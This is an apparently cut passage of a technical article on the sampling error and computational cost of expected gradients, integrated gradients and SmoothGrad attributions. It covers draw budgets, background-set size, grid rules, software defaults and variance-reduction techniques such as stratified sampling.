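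For example, suppose two features have exact attributions of 0.50 and 0.45, and a single-draw estimate of each has a standard deviation of 1. For the estimates to be in the right order 97.5% of the time, the gap of 0.05 has to be 1.96 standard errors of the difference.

| Correlation between the two single-draw values | Variance of the difference | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 310 |
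| 0 | 2.0 | 3,070 |
| −0.9 | 3.8 | 5,840 |

All three rows have the same error bars on the individual features, so comparing error bars cannot distinguish them. If the software keeps the value from each draw, the user can instead subtract one feature's value from the other's within every draw and use the standard deviation of those differences in the planning rule, with the gap as ε. The required number of draws grows with the inverse square of the gap, so separating two nearly tied features would take impractically many draws.

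Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much this matters. They explained each prediction of a fixed, trained model five times, each time with a new random background set of 100 rows. Their main tests used KernelSHAP and a related method, not expected gradients. On a credit-scoring dataset with ten features and a neural network for tabular data, the overall distance between two runs' attributions almost never reached their reference level for randomly generated attributions. But the top three features differed in 49% of comparisons between runs, and the top feature in 43%.

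On two smaller datasets, the top feature changed in only 4% and 6% of the comparisons. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the reordering happens where attributions are close in size, as one would expect from the formula for the difference. Their percentages do not carry over to expected gradients, because KernelSHAP has different sampling noise. But near-ties are a property of the model and the input, so they will be hard to rank with any method that estimates attributions by sampling.

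### Too few draws, or too small a background set

A larger N only brings the estimate closer to the average over the background set. If that set is a small sample of the population, its average has a second error, which more draws from it do not reduce.

Suppose someone picks K rows at random from a large population to form the background set, and then makes N draws from those rows. With B and W as before, for the variance between baselines and along paths, the variance of the estimate around the population's attribution is approximately

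B/K + (B + W)/N

The second term is the one that the planning rule controls. The first stays where it is however large N becomes. This table gives the resulting standard error in the running example, as a percentage of the exact attribution of 0.667:

| Rows in background set K | N = 200 | N = 1,500 | N = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.8% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| 100 | 6.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 4.4% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
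| 50,000 | 4.2% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

With 100 background rows, the budget of 1,500 draws gives a margin of about 0.06 instead of the planned 0.02. The larger error can't be detected from the pilot run, because its draws come from the same 100 rows, but only by using a new background set. If the user wants to compare against exactly these 100 rows, the first term does not apply and the original plan is correct.

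Research on other SHAP methods supports the first term. In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) explained the predictions of a small neural network that predicts deaths in intensive care. They used DeepExplainer, a SHAP method that compares the input with every row of the background set. For each background size from 100 to 1,000 rows, they drew 100 background sets and measured how much the attributions varied.

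For a patient's age, their measure of variance fell from 153 with 100 rows to 22 with 500 and 11 with 1,000. The 1/K rule predicts that the variance halves from 500 to 1,000 rows, and for the median of the 21 variables in their table it fell to 51% of its value at 500 rows. From 100 to 500 rows the median fell to 15%, somewhat better than the predicted 20%.

Rankings stabilized more slowly. Yuan and colleagues ranked the variables by their total importance over all patients, split each ranking into quarters and compared each quarter across background sets. With 1,000 rows, the average overlap was 0.94 for the top quarter, 0.86 for the second and 0.99 for the bottom, where 1 means identical membership. They conclude that SHAP ranks the most and least important variables more reliably than those in the middle. The measure probably explains part of that pattern, since a variable can leave a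 middle quarter in two directions but the top or bottom quarter in only one.

Hwang and colleagues also varied the background size. On the credit-scoring data, the share of comparisons with different top three features fell from 49% with 100 rows to 19% with 1,600. On a small diabetes dataset, using every training row reduced the disagreement to about zero. On German credit data, the neural networks still had 9% to 13% disagreement with every training row, because KernelSHAP also samples combinations of features and there were too many to try. Expected gradients would also still have noise from sampling α, even with every training row.

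Yuan and colleagues recommend the largest background set that is computationally feasible, since DeepExplainer's computation grows in proportion to the number of rows. This advice is easier to follow for expected gradients, because the number of gradient evaluations depends on N and not on K. Drawing 200 baselines from 50,000 rows takes the same number of evaluations as drawing 200 from 100 rows. The larger set mostly needs more memory. Yuan and colleagues report that SHAP's documentation suggests 100 random training rows as an adequate background set, but there is little reason to stop at 100 if the whole training set is available and fits in memory.

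Hwang and colleagues tried using k-means to replace the data with a few cluster centres, and found that repeated runs agreed much better with each other. On the credit-scoring data, however, the attributions were roughly three to eight times further from those for the full training set than with randomly chosen rows. They point out that a compressed background set defines a different target, so the runs may agree with each other while estimating a different quantity.

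### The convergence check behind the figure of 200

Erion and colleagues tested how many draws expected gradients needs before comparing it with other attribution methods. They used a synthetic dataset called Correlated Groups 60, which has 1,000 samples with 60 features. The features have a mean of zero and a variance of about one, and the label is a linear function of them. Some features come in groups of three with a correlation of 0.99.

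They computed reference attributions for all 1,000 samples, using the full dataset as the 1,000 background samples. They then repeated the explanations with fewer background samples and averaged the absolute difference from the reference over all inputs and features. To them, the attributions seemed well converged by 100 to 200 background samples, and they used 200 for the rest of the benchmark.

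This was a sensible check for that benchmark, but it is weak evidence for a general rule. On linear axes, a curve that falls as 1/√N always looks flat by 100 or 200 draws. Whatever σ is, the error is 90% below its single-draw value at N = 100 and 93% below it at N = 200. A model with ten times the noise would seem to level off in the same place, but with ten times the error. Whether 200 draws are enough depends on how large the remaining error is compared with the attributions that matter.

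The test problem was also easy. A network that has learned a linear function well is close to linear, so α should add little noise. The error at 200 draws should therefore be near the 7% of |w_i| calculated above. Nothing in the data would make the model saturate the way an image classifier can. The check also treats the 1,000 samples as the whole population, so it cannot detect error from a small background set.

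Averaging the error over all inputs and features can hide large errors in a few of them, and it does not show whether the features are ranked correctly. The benchmark depends on this ranking because it hides features in order of their attributions and measures how the output changes. The shared draws probably helped with the ranking. If the model gives equal weight w to two features with a correlation of 0.99, the standard error of the difference between their attributions at 200 draws is about 1% of |w|, compared with 7% for each attribution alone.

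Erion and colleagues also used 200 draws to explain Inception V4's predictions and 100 for maps of small images of digits and objects. The synthetic data provide little evidence about whether those numbers were large enough for images.

### Software defaults and published budgets

SHAP's default is also 200 and Captum's is 5, while *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* used 500 for its figures and its tests of different baselines. The R package innsight defaults to n = 50, and its *Expected Gradients* page describes n as the number of samples both from the reference values and along the path. That could mean 50 random pairs or 50 points on each of 50 paths. The page's formula averages over pairs, which suggests 50 random pairs.

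The next table applies these numbers to three cases. The saturating case is the earlier example where the size of the change varies by a third between baselines.

| Source | Draws | Running example: error as % of attribution | Linear model, unit-variance feature: error as % of the weight | Saturating model: error as % of the mean total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | 5 | 26% | 45% | 142% |
| innsight, if n counts pairs | 50 | 8% | 14% | 45% |
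| SHAP | 200 | 4% | 7% | 22% |
| *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* | 500 | 3% | 4% | 14% |

If innsight's n instead means 50 points on each of 50 paths, the error in the running example falls only from 8% to 6%, with 50 times as many gradient evaluations.

Captum's default of five draws is too few for an explanation people will rely on. In the saturating case, all five draws miss the steep stretch 59% of the time, and the attributions then add up to zero. The default may be useful for checking that the code runs. If the user supplies no baselines, both Captum and innsight use an all-zero baseline, which gives a noisy version of integrated gradients. The user therefore has to set both the baselines and the number of draws to get what most people mean by expected gradients.

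None of these defaults adapts to the model. SHAP's default of 200 samples gives a standard error of 4% in one column and 22% in another, and users cannot tell from the default which column is closer to their own case. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* acknowledges a related problem with its own tests, which used 500 samples for every method even though a constant baseline tends to need fewer than a distribution of baselines. It leaves open how to compare the methods fairly.

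Recent papers do not always give enough detail to work out the error. *Multistep and Multivariate Time Series Explainability with GradientSHAP* (Southam, Fan and Li, 2026) explains day-ahead forecasts of wind power. It criticizes many studies using the method for omitting the size of the background set, and reports its own as 5,000 rows. It also mentions 300 samples for "testing and explanation generation", which appears to be the number of inputs explained, not the number of draws per input. If the study kept SHAP's default of 200 draws, each explanation used at most 200 of the 5,000 rows. The background set would then be more than large enough, and the number of draws would be the main limit on accuracy.

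Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Integrated Gradients for Feature Attribution*, used only 5 to 10 baselines per image to explain image classifiers on ImageNet and COCO, two large photo collections. They describe expected gradients as an average of complete integrated gradients values, so the choice of points along the path may have added little noise. But in the running example, variation between baselines alone would produce an error of 14% to 20% of the attribution with that few baselines.

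Tran and colleagues propose giving more weight to baselines whose attributions pick out pixels that strongly affect the model's output. Their weighted version beat the plain average by 24% to 35% on a test that removes the highest-ranked pixels and measures how quickly the model loses confidence. The advantage is over expected gradients with 5 to 10 baselines, and it could be larger or smaller if both methods used several hundred.

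They also prove that their weighting reduces the variance, assuming each baseline's weight is inversely proportional to the variance of its attributions. The proof is sound for variance, but they also call the result a minimum-variance unbiased estimator, which would require every baseline to have the same expected attribution. Expected attributions generally differ between baselines, so the weighted average converges to a different value from expected gradients as the number of baselines grows.

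## How does the cost compare with integrated gradients and SmoothGrad?

Gradient evaluations take up nearly all the computing time in these methods, so we can compare the methods by counting evaluations. For example, 200 evaluations are enough for one expected gradients map from 200 draws, two integrated gradients maps with 100 steps each, or four SmoothGrad maps with 50 noisy copies each. In the table, m is the number of points on each path, n is the number of baselines, and N is the number of draws or noisy copies.

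| Method | Gradient evaluations per input | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, one baseline | m | 100 steps: 100 |
| Expected gradients | N | 200 draws: 200 |
| Integrated gradients averaged over n baselines | nm | 10 baselines × 100 steps: 1,000 |
| SmoothGrad | N | 50 noisy copies: 50 |
| SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients | Nm | 50 noisy copies × 100 steps: 5,000 |

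Mei and Lin give the same count for integrated gradients, with a running time of about m times that of a single gradient.

The counts in the two rows with a product can become very large. *XU-RS* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, averages integrated gradients over 128 reference inputs, with 512 points for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five. That comes to 73,216 gradient evaluations, not counting the earlier runs and checks. If the goal is the average over exactly those 128 references, using this many points removes nearly all the error. If the references stand in for a larger population, the variation between them remains a source of error. With the variances of the running example, the result would then be only as precise as an average of 224 single draws.

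### Time and memory

Singhi and Kumari (2024), in *Strengthening Interpretability*, report that computing 128-step maps of this kind for roughly 35,000 photographs took about nine hours per model and method on one NVIDIA V100 graphics card. That is just under a second per image, or about 140 gradient evaluations per second. At the same rate, 200 draws of expected gradients would take about 1.4 seconds per image, and SmoothGrad with 50 noisy copies and 128 steps for each would take about 46 seconds.

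This speed depends on batching, which means sending many points through the network at once. All three methods allow it, because no point depends on the gradient at another. A backward pass uses the intermediate results of the forward pass, so memory use grows with batch size. It doesn't have to grow with N, since the software can process 200 points in four batches of 50 and add each batch's results to a running total.

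The running total for a 224 by 224 pixel colour image takes 0.6 megabytes. Keeping all 200 single-draw maps would take 120 megabytes, but a second running total, of the squared values, is enough to calculate a standard error for every pixel.

Expected gradients also has to store its background set. A set of 50,000 such images takes up 30 gigabytes in the usual 32-bit format, or 7.5 gigabytes with one byte per value. Integrated gradients needs only one baseline, and SmoothGrad needs none. But the set can stay in ordinary memory or on disk, since only the baselines in the current batch have to be on the graphics card.

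### Equal cost, different answers

Two methods that use the same number of evaluations can give different answers because they estimate different quantities. The next table shows the results for f(x) = x² at x = 1 with 200 evaluations. The noise in SmoothGrad has a standard deviation of 0.15, and the grid points are the midpoints of equal intervals.

| Method | Use of 200 evaluations | Exact value | Typical error |
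|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 200 grid points | 1 | 0 |
| Expected gradients | 200 draws | 0.667 | 0.028 |
| Integrated gradients averaged over baselines | 10 baselines × 20 grid points | 0.667 | 0.094 |
| SmoothGrad | 200 noisy copies | 2 | 0.021 |
| SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 10 noisy copies × 20 grid points | 1.023 | 0.095 |

Integrated gradients has no error here, but its answer is 50% larger than expected gradients' answer. More steps would not remove the difference, because integrated gradients compares f(1) with f(0), while expected gradients compares f(1) with the average output over the baselines. SmoothGrad's value of 2 is a slope, not a share of any change in output. It makes sense to choose a method that answers the question at hand before comparing costs.

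The 10 × 20 design in the last row is inefficient for the same reason as with baselines. Using 200 noisy copies with one random interpolation point each reduces the typical error from 0.095 to 0.048. The smoothing options in SHAP and Captum already work this way, so they need N gradient evaluations instead of Nm.

### How fast a grid converges

With a single baseline, the error of integrated gradients comes from replacing an integral with a sum over a grid. Call the single-draw value at position α on the path h(α). The endpoint rule splits the path into m equal steps and uses the value of h at the end of each one. The midpoint rule uses the value in the middle of each step, and the trapezoid rule averages the values at its two ends. If h is smooth, the errors are approximately

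endpoint: (h(1) − h(0))/(2m)

midpoint: −(h′(1) − h′(0))/(24m²)

trapezoid: (h′(1) − h′(0))/(12m²)

When h rises along the path, the value at the end of a step is too high for the whole step, and these errors add up. A midpoint value is too high for one half of the step and too low for the other, so most of the error cancels, leaving only the effect of curvature. The trapezoid rule reduces the error similarly with one extra gradient evaluation, at α = 0. It differs from the endpoint rule only in giving half weight to each end of the path.

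ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so they are not smooth in this sense. Their gradient stays constant between jumps. A rule makes no error on a step without a jump. On a step with a jump of size J, the midpoint and trapezoid rules can be off by up to J/(2m) in either direction, depending on where the jump falls. The endpoint rule can be off by up to J/m, always in the direction of the jump. All three errors therefore typically shrink in proportion to 1/m, but the midpoint and trapezoid rules still have an advantage because their errors at different jumps tend to cancel.

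Two small examples, each with a baseline of 0 and an exact attribution of 1, show both rates. The first is the smooth function f(x) = x³ at x = 1. The second is the earlier ReLU function, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), now at x = 3, so the gradient jumps a third of the way along the path. The table's values for random points are standard errors.

| Rule | Smooth, m = 20 | Smooth, m = 200 | ReLU, m = 20 | ReLU, m = 200 |
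|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | 7.6% | 0.75% | 10% | 1% |
| Trapezoid | 0.13% | 0.0013% | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| Midpoint | 0.06% | 0.0006% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Random points | 20% | 6.3% | 32% | 10% |

Using ten times as many points divides the grid errors by ten or a hundred, but divides the random error by only 3.2. Matching the accuracy of 20 midpoints would take about two million random points in the smooth example and 800 in the ReLU example.

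Butler, Feng and Djurić (2024), in *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes*, tested these rules on Gaussian processes (smooth statistical models) whose integrated gradients they could calculate exactly. One model predicted wine quality from 11 chemical measurements. The trapezoid rule was much more accurate than the endpoint rule. They also note that inputs far from the baseline need more steps, because the gradient varies more along a longer path.

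Their experiment included Simpson's rule, which is normally even more accurate on smooth functions. But the formula they print weights the start, middle and end of each step 1:2:1 instead of Simpson's 1:4:1, which makes it the trapezoid rule with twice as many steps. If their code uses the same formula, we can learn little about Simpson's rule from the comparison.

For some models, a short grid can be exact. Gauss–Legendre quadrature chooses both the positions and the weights of its m points, so it integrates any polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1 without error. With one point it is the midpoint rule, which is why a single midpoint was exact for f(x) = x². Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed a graph neural network around this property in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*. They replaced its ReLUs and normalisation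 layers with polynomial or linear operations, so that with four layers the gradient is a polynomial of degree at most 15 along any path. Eight points are then enough, and in their tests the only remaining error in the total came from rounding.

The polynomial model was slightly more accurate than a standard network of the same size on one of five datasets and less than one percentage point worse on the other four. The guarantee covers only polynomial models, so it does not hold for a network with a ReLU or a softmax (the usual last step that turns scores into probabilities). It can therefore help someone who is still choosing a model, but not someone who has to explain an existing image classifier.

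### How many steps integrated gradients needs in practice

The usual advice for integrated gradients has been to use 20 to 300 steps, enough to bring the sum of the attributions within 5% of the change in output. Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, measured that error for the image classifier InceptionV3 on about 40,000 photographs that it classified correctly. With evenly spaced points, the average error was 71% at 16 steps and 6.6% at 128. If the error keeps falling in inverse proportion to the number of steps, reaching 5% would take about 170 steps, which is within the recommended range, but 20 steps would be far too few for this model.

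Swain and Singhi's method, RiemannOpt, places the points where the gradient changes fastest. They first computed gradients at 128 points for each of 200 images and averaged how quickly the gradient changed at each position on the path. They then searched for the set of points with the smallest bound on the error,

½ Σ |h′(α_k)| (α_{k+1} − α_k)²

and used the same points for every image. The preparation takes 25,600 gradient evaluations, or less than one per image when spread over 40,000 images. With a black baseline, the gradient changes fastest at around α = 0.1, where the picture becomes bright enough for the model to recognise, so more of the points go there.

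The bound is smallest when the density of points is proportional to the square root of |h′|, so a stretch where the gradient changes four times as fast should have points twice as close together. Suppose |h′| is 81 on the first tenth of the path and 1 on the rest. The best spacing then reduces the bound to 36% of its value for even spacing. Better spacing reduces only the constant, because the bound is still proportional to 1/m.

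Singhi and Kumari also studied step counts, testing ten image classifiers with 8 to 128 steps. One of their measures was the insertion score, which is computed by adding pixels to an empty or blurred image in order of attribution and recording how quickly the model's confidence recovers. A higher score means a better ranking of the pixels. The table combines the two studies.

| Study | Measure | 16 steps | 32 steps | 64 steps | 128 steps |
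|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swain and Singhi | InceptionV3, error of the total, even spacing | 71% | 37% | 17% | 6.6% |
| Swain and Singhi | InceptionV3, error of the total, optimised points | 40% | 22% | 12% | 6.5% |
| Singhi and Kumari | InceptionV3, insertion score | 0.125 | 0.129 | 0.133 | 0.135 |
| Singhi and Kumari | ResNet152V2, insertion score | 0.173 | 0.176 | 0.181 | 0.197 |

The optimised points help most when there are few of them. Sixteen optimised points are about as accurate as 29 evenly spaced ones, but at 128 points there is hardly any difference. Swain and Singhi claim up to a fourfold saving in computation, but by this measure the fourfold figure comes from a variant of integrated gradients that starts from a blurred image, not from the standard method.

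Singhi and Kumari conclude from their plots for InceptionV3 that each additional step beyond about 32 brings only a marginal gain. At 32 steps, the insertion score was within 5% of its value at 128, but the sum of the attributions was still off by 37%. Apparently, the ranking of pixels can be about as good as it will get while the attribution values are still badly wrong. A user who only wants a picture can therefore use fewer steps than one who wants to report the values.

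But the appendix tables show a different pattern for two of the ten models. For ResNet152V2, the score rose by only 0.009 between 8 and 64 steps and then by 0.016 between 64 and 128. ResNet101V2 showed the same pattern. Both models were still improving well past 32 steps, and the study doesn't show where the improvement stops.

Language models seem to need more steps. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tested nine step counts between 100 and 1,500. The error levelled off at around 500 steps for the Falcon, Llama and Mistral models. Qwen was more variable and converged more slowly, so the study used 1,000 steps for it. Explaining one output from such a model with a single baseline can therefore take more gradient evaluations than SHAP's default for expected gradients.

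For a piecewise linear network, one can also avoid the grid by finding every jump along the path and adding up the pieces exactly. Swain and Singhi discuss one such method, ExactLine, and say it takes about 14,000 gradients per image for large models. It doesn't work for networks with attention or certain normalisation layers, because these networks are not piecewise linear.

### Why expected gradients takes longer to add up

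*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* plots the running total of the attributions and finds that expected gradients converges to completeness more slowly than integrated gradients with the same number of samples. The rates above explain why. In the saturating example, where the output changes only in the first tenth of the path, integrated gradients with 500 evenly spaced points misses the total by at most 2%. The typical error for expected gradients with 500 draws is 3/√500, or 13%, if the total change is the same for every baseline.

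In the running example, suppose we want an error of 1% of the attribution. Integrated gradients needs 100 steps with the endpoint rule and a single step with the midpoint rule. Expected gradients needs

N = (7/45)/(0.01 × 2/3)² = 3,500 draws

Putting a fine grid on every path would not give expected gradients the faster rate, because the sampling error from the baselines would remain.

The comparison changes if the background set is small enough to use in full. In the running example, using 100 rows with 20 midpoints each takes 2,000 evaluations and gives the exact average over those rows, whereas 2,000 random draws have a standard error of 1.3%. For a real network, the midpoint grid would leave some error, but with one or two hundred rows it can be more efficient than random sampling when high precision is needed. With 50,000 rows, even one point per row would take 50,000 evaluations.

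The article leaves open whether avoiding the blind spots of a single baseline justifies slower convergence. Slower convergence only adds computing time, because extra draws can make the sampling error as small as desired, whereas a single baseline's blind spots remain no matter how many steps are used.

### How many noisy copies SmoothGrad needs

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, start from the observation that a network's gradient can fluctuate sharply between two images that look identical to a person. They therefore average it over a neighbourhood of the input:

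SmoothGrad_i(x) = (1/N) [ ∂f(x + ε⁽¹⁾)/∂x_i + … + ∂f(x + ε⁽ᴺ⁾)/∂x_i ]

Each ε is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. In the SmoothGrad paper's experiments with an Inception model, the maps were clearest when σ was 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and they changed little beyond 50 noisy copies.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, describe SmoothGrad as a Monte Carlo estimate of a convolution, which averages the gradient over all points around x, weighted by the noise density. In their example, the map for an image of a dog stabilizes at around 50 to 70 noisy copies.

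Both figures come from looking at pictures. Sampling noise falls as 1/√N here too, so it is 14% of the noise in a single map with 50 copies and 10% with 100. That difference is hard to see in a picture, but it might still matter for ranking individual pixels.

Averaging more copies also can't remove everything that looks like noise. According to Zhou and colleagues, adding noise makes some pixels darker than black or brighter than white, values that don't occur in the training data. With σ at 20% of the range, this happened to 12.6% of pixel values in a test with 1,000 images. They call the effect of these values "inherent noise", but statistically it is part of the average being estimated, not sampling error. Their alternative, AdaptGrad, uses less noise for pixels near either limit, so that at least 95% of the noisy values stay within the range. It therefore estimates a different average.

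There is also a mathematical bound on the number of copies. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that the whole map is within a distance e of its expected value, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

N ≥ C (L/e)² ln(d/δ)

Here L is an upper limit on the size of the gradient, d is the number of features, and C is an unspecified constant. The bound has the same form as Hoeffding's inequality and the same drawback for deep networks, but it grows very slowly with the number of features. With δ = 0.05 and the same L, the bound is only 2.8 times larger for a colour image with 150,528 features than for an input with 10.

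The same paper proves that SmoothGrad has the same expected value as C-LIME, a method that fits a linear model to the outputs for noisy copies of the input. C-LIME needs only forward passes, so each copy takes less computation. But the paper's bound for C-LIME grows in proportion to d ln(d/δ), so the saving per copy could easily disappear for an image.

In experiments, the two methods gave nearly the same explanations with as few as 100 copies, far fewer than the bounds suggest. The networks had only ten units in each hidden layer and at most 15 input features, so this is weak evidence for image classifiers. With a smaller σ, the methods agreed with fewer copies. We should expect this for SmoothGrad, since the gradients vary less when the input has less noise.

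### Expected gradients with noise as the baseline

SmoothGrad and expected gradients look most alike when the baselines are noisy copies of the input. Let x' = x + ε, where each feature has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Then x − x' = −ε, and the interpolation point is

x' + α(x − x') = x + (1 − α)ε

so the single-draw value is

G_i = −ε_i × ∂f/∂x_i, with the gradient taken at x + (1 − α)ε

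*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* derives the same expression but prints ε_i where the substitution gives −ε_i. The printed formula would reverse the sign of every attribution, but the reversal would not be visible in the article's maps, which show absolute values.

The article compares this with the version of SmoothGrad that multiplies each gradient by the noisy input. That version uses the factor x_i + ε_i instead of −ε_i and always takes the gradient at the noisy copy, which corresponds to α = 0. The formulas are similar and each draw takes one gradient evaluation, but the two methods need very different numbers of draws.

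To see this, suppose σ is small and f is smooth. Write f_i for the first derivative at x and f_ij for the second derivatives. Expanding the gradient around x gives

G_i ≈ −ε_i f_i − (1 − α) Σ_j ε_i ε_j f_ij

The first term averages to zero, because the noise is as likely to be positive as negative. In the second term, ε_i ε_j averages to zero unless j = i, when it averages to σ², and 1 − α averages to 1/2. So

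E[G_i] ≈ −σ² f_ii/2

The baselines are centered on x, some higher and some lower, so the effect of the slope of f cancels when their outputs are averaged. Only the curvature of f makes that average differ from f(x).

The noise in a single draw comes mainly from the first term and has a standard deviation of about σ|f_i|. As σ shrinks, the noise shrinks in proportion to σ but the attribution shrinks in proportion to σ². Getting the standard error down to 10% of the attribution therefore takes about

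N = 400 f_i²/(σ² f_ii²)

draws, so halving σ makes the budget four times as large. (Using −ε alongside every ε would cancel the first term and most of this noise.)

SmoothGrad without the extra factor behaves in the opposite way. Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, expand its expected value as

f_i + (σ²/2) Σ_j f_ijj + higher powers of σ

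The leading term in Seo and colleagues' expansion of SmoothGrad is the gradient itself, which doesn't shrink with σ. The expansion is the Taylor series of the convolution that Zhou and colleagues describe, so the two results are compatible. Seo and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad does not really smooth the gradient because no term in the expansion looks like smoothing, but the convolution is a smoothing operation.

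For f(x) = x² at x = 1, we can calculate both methods exactly. The budgets in this table are for a standard error of 10% of the exact value.

| σ | Expected gradients: exact value | Single-draw standard deviation | Draws needed | SmoothGrad: exact value | Single-copy standard deviation | Copies needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 2.65 | 700 | 2 | 2 | 100 |
| 0.1 | −0.01 | 0.20 | 40,300 | 2 | 0.2 | 1 |
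| 0.01 | −0.0001 | 0.02 | 4,000,000 | 2 | 0.02 | 1 |

The evidence that SmoothGrad maps change little beyond about 50 noisy copies therefore can't justify using 50 draws for expected gradients with a narrow Gaussian baseline.

The calculation changes near the limits of the pixel range, where the noise in the article is truncated. The baseline for a black pixel, for example, can only be brighter than the pixel, so the first term no longer averages to zero. The attribution is then proportional to σ and takes fewer draws to estimate.

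For a ReLU network the problem can be worse than in the table. If the noise is too small to reach the next jump in the gradient, the model is exactly linear over all the baselines. The exact attribution for a pixel well inside the range is then zero, so every draw is just noise. The average of N draws has a typical absolute value of about 0.8σ|f_i|/√N, which is largest for pixels with a steep gradient. Plotted as absolute values, this noise would look like a speckled version of the plain gradient map. Most software scales the colours to the largest values in the map, so the noise would look just as bright with 5,000 draws as with 50.

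## How much can stratified sampling and other variance reduction save?

We can reduce the error of expected gradients without taking more draws by arranging the draws to cover the baselines and the path more evenly than independent draws would. In the running example, 200 draws arranged this way are as precise as about 1,000 independent ones.

Real models will often gain less. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on expected gradients in which carefully chosen baselines matched the accuracy of two to three times as many random ones. The case for the other techniques rests on calculation and on measurements from related estimators.

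### Three sources of variance

The between-baseline variance B and the within-path variance W can't tell us how much each technique will save, because W mixes two effects. Single-draw values may be higher towards one end of the path whatever the baseline is, and the pattern along the path may also differ from baseline to baseline. To separate them, we can write the single-draw value as

G(x', α) = μ + b(x') + a(α) + r(x', α)

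Here μ is the exact attribution. The main effect of the baseline, b(x'), is the integrated gradients value for that baseline minus μ. The main effect of α, a(α), is the average single-draw value at that position over all baselines, minus μ. The interaction, r(x', α), is the remainder. Because x' and α are independent, these parts are uncorrelated and their variances add. The variance of b is B, and the variances of a and r sum to W.

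For f(x) = x² at x = 1 with uniform baselines, the main effects are

b(x') = 1/3 − x'² and a(α) = (2α − 1)/3

The first of the three draws worked out by hand had x' = 0.1 and α = 0.9. Its value of 1.638 splits into 0.667 + 0.323 + 0.267 + 0.381, where the last term is the interaction. The interaction is large because the gradient rises more along a long path than a short one, and this draw fell near the end of a long path.

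| Part | Variance | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12/135 | 12/21, or 57% |
| α | 5/135 | 5/21, or 24% |
| Interaction | 4/135 | 4/21, or 19% |
| Total | 21/135 | 100% |

A pilot run can estimate these shares for a real model. Each block of the pilot evaluates all four combinations of two random baselines and two random values of α. Over many blocks, the covariance between results with the same baseline but different α estimates the baseline part of the variance, and the covariance between results with the same α but different baselines estimates the α part. Subtracting both from the total variance leaves the interaction.

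### Spreading α evenly

Stratified sampling divides a range into equal parts and draws a fixed number of points from each. For α, we can cut the path into N equal slices and use each slice once:

α_j = (j − 1 + U_j)/N, for j = 1, …, N

where each U_j is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. A randomly chosen α_j is still uniform on the whole path, so the estimate remains unbiased, and the number of gradient evaluations doesn't change.

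Spreading the α values this evenly makes the main effect of α average out almost exactly. The baseline effect remains because the baselines are still random, and the interaction remains because each slice is paired with only one random baseline. In the running example, the variance per draw falls from 21/135 to 16/135, and the standard error with 200 draws falls from 0.028 to 0.024. Independent sampling would need 62 more draws to reach the same standard error.

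Stratification can't increase the estimate's variance if each stratum gets draws in proportion to its probability. Dai and Koczor (2026), in *Stratified Sampling for Quasi-Probability Decompositions*, give a short proof for a problem in quantum computing, where the random choice is between variants of a circuit. The variance falls by exactly the variance of the strata's means divided by the number of draws. In their simulations, stratification removed about 10% of the variance when measurement noise dominated and up to 60–80% in an idealised case without that noise. It didn't reduce the measurement noise itself, just as stratifying α doesn't reduce the variation between baselines.

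Stratifying α can help much more for models that saturate than it does in the running example. In the earlier saturating example, the output changes only in the first tenth of every path, and the size of the change varies by a third between baselines. The α effect there accounts for 89% of the variance of the total attribution. With 200 independent draws, the number that land on the steep stretch varies around an average of 20, whereas stratifying α makes it exactly 20 every time. This reduces the standard error from 22% to 7.5% of the mean total, which would take about 1,800 independent draws to match.

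That result depends on the steep stretch being in the same place on every path. If it is instead equally likely to be in any tenth of the path, depending on the baseline, the average over baselines is the same at every α, so there is no α effect and stratification saves nothing. Swain and Singhi found that, with a black baseline, an image classifier's gradient changes fastest at about the same position for many photographs. The positions may line up less well when the baselines are other photographs, which is a reason to check the α share in a pilot.

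Unless the baselines are independent random picks, we also have to match the slices to them in random order. If the software goes through a sorted background set while α rises from 0 to 1, it pairs the early rows only with small values of α. In the running example, sorting the baselines from 0 to 1 would give an average of 1/2 instead of 2/3, however many draws we took. Shuffling either the slices or the baselines prevents this.

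The slices should also go to different baselines. If we use 100 baselines and draw one point from each half of every path, the variance per gradient evaluation is 26/135, which is worse than with no stratification. Bettencourt, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Variance Reduction for Gradients from Diffusion Teachers*, do stratify within each unit, but each of their units takes a lot of computation. In one of their applications, an image generator guides the construction of a 3D model. Each unit is a rendered view of the model, and several random draws that take little computation can share it.

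### Putting more draws where the gradient is steep

Bettencourt and colleagues also use importance sampling, which means drawing more often from the regions that contribute most and dividing each value by how much more often its region is drawn. For expected gradients, we would draw α from a density q(α) and average G/q(α), which leaves the expected value unchanged.

In the saturating example, giving each draw a 50% chance of landing in the first tenth of the path reduces the variance to about an eighth of its value under uniform sampling. Fixing the share of draws in that tenth at exactly half reduces it to a forty-fifth of the uniform value, and the standard error with 200 draws is then 3.3%.

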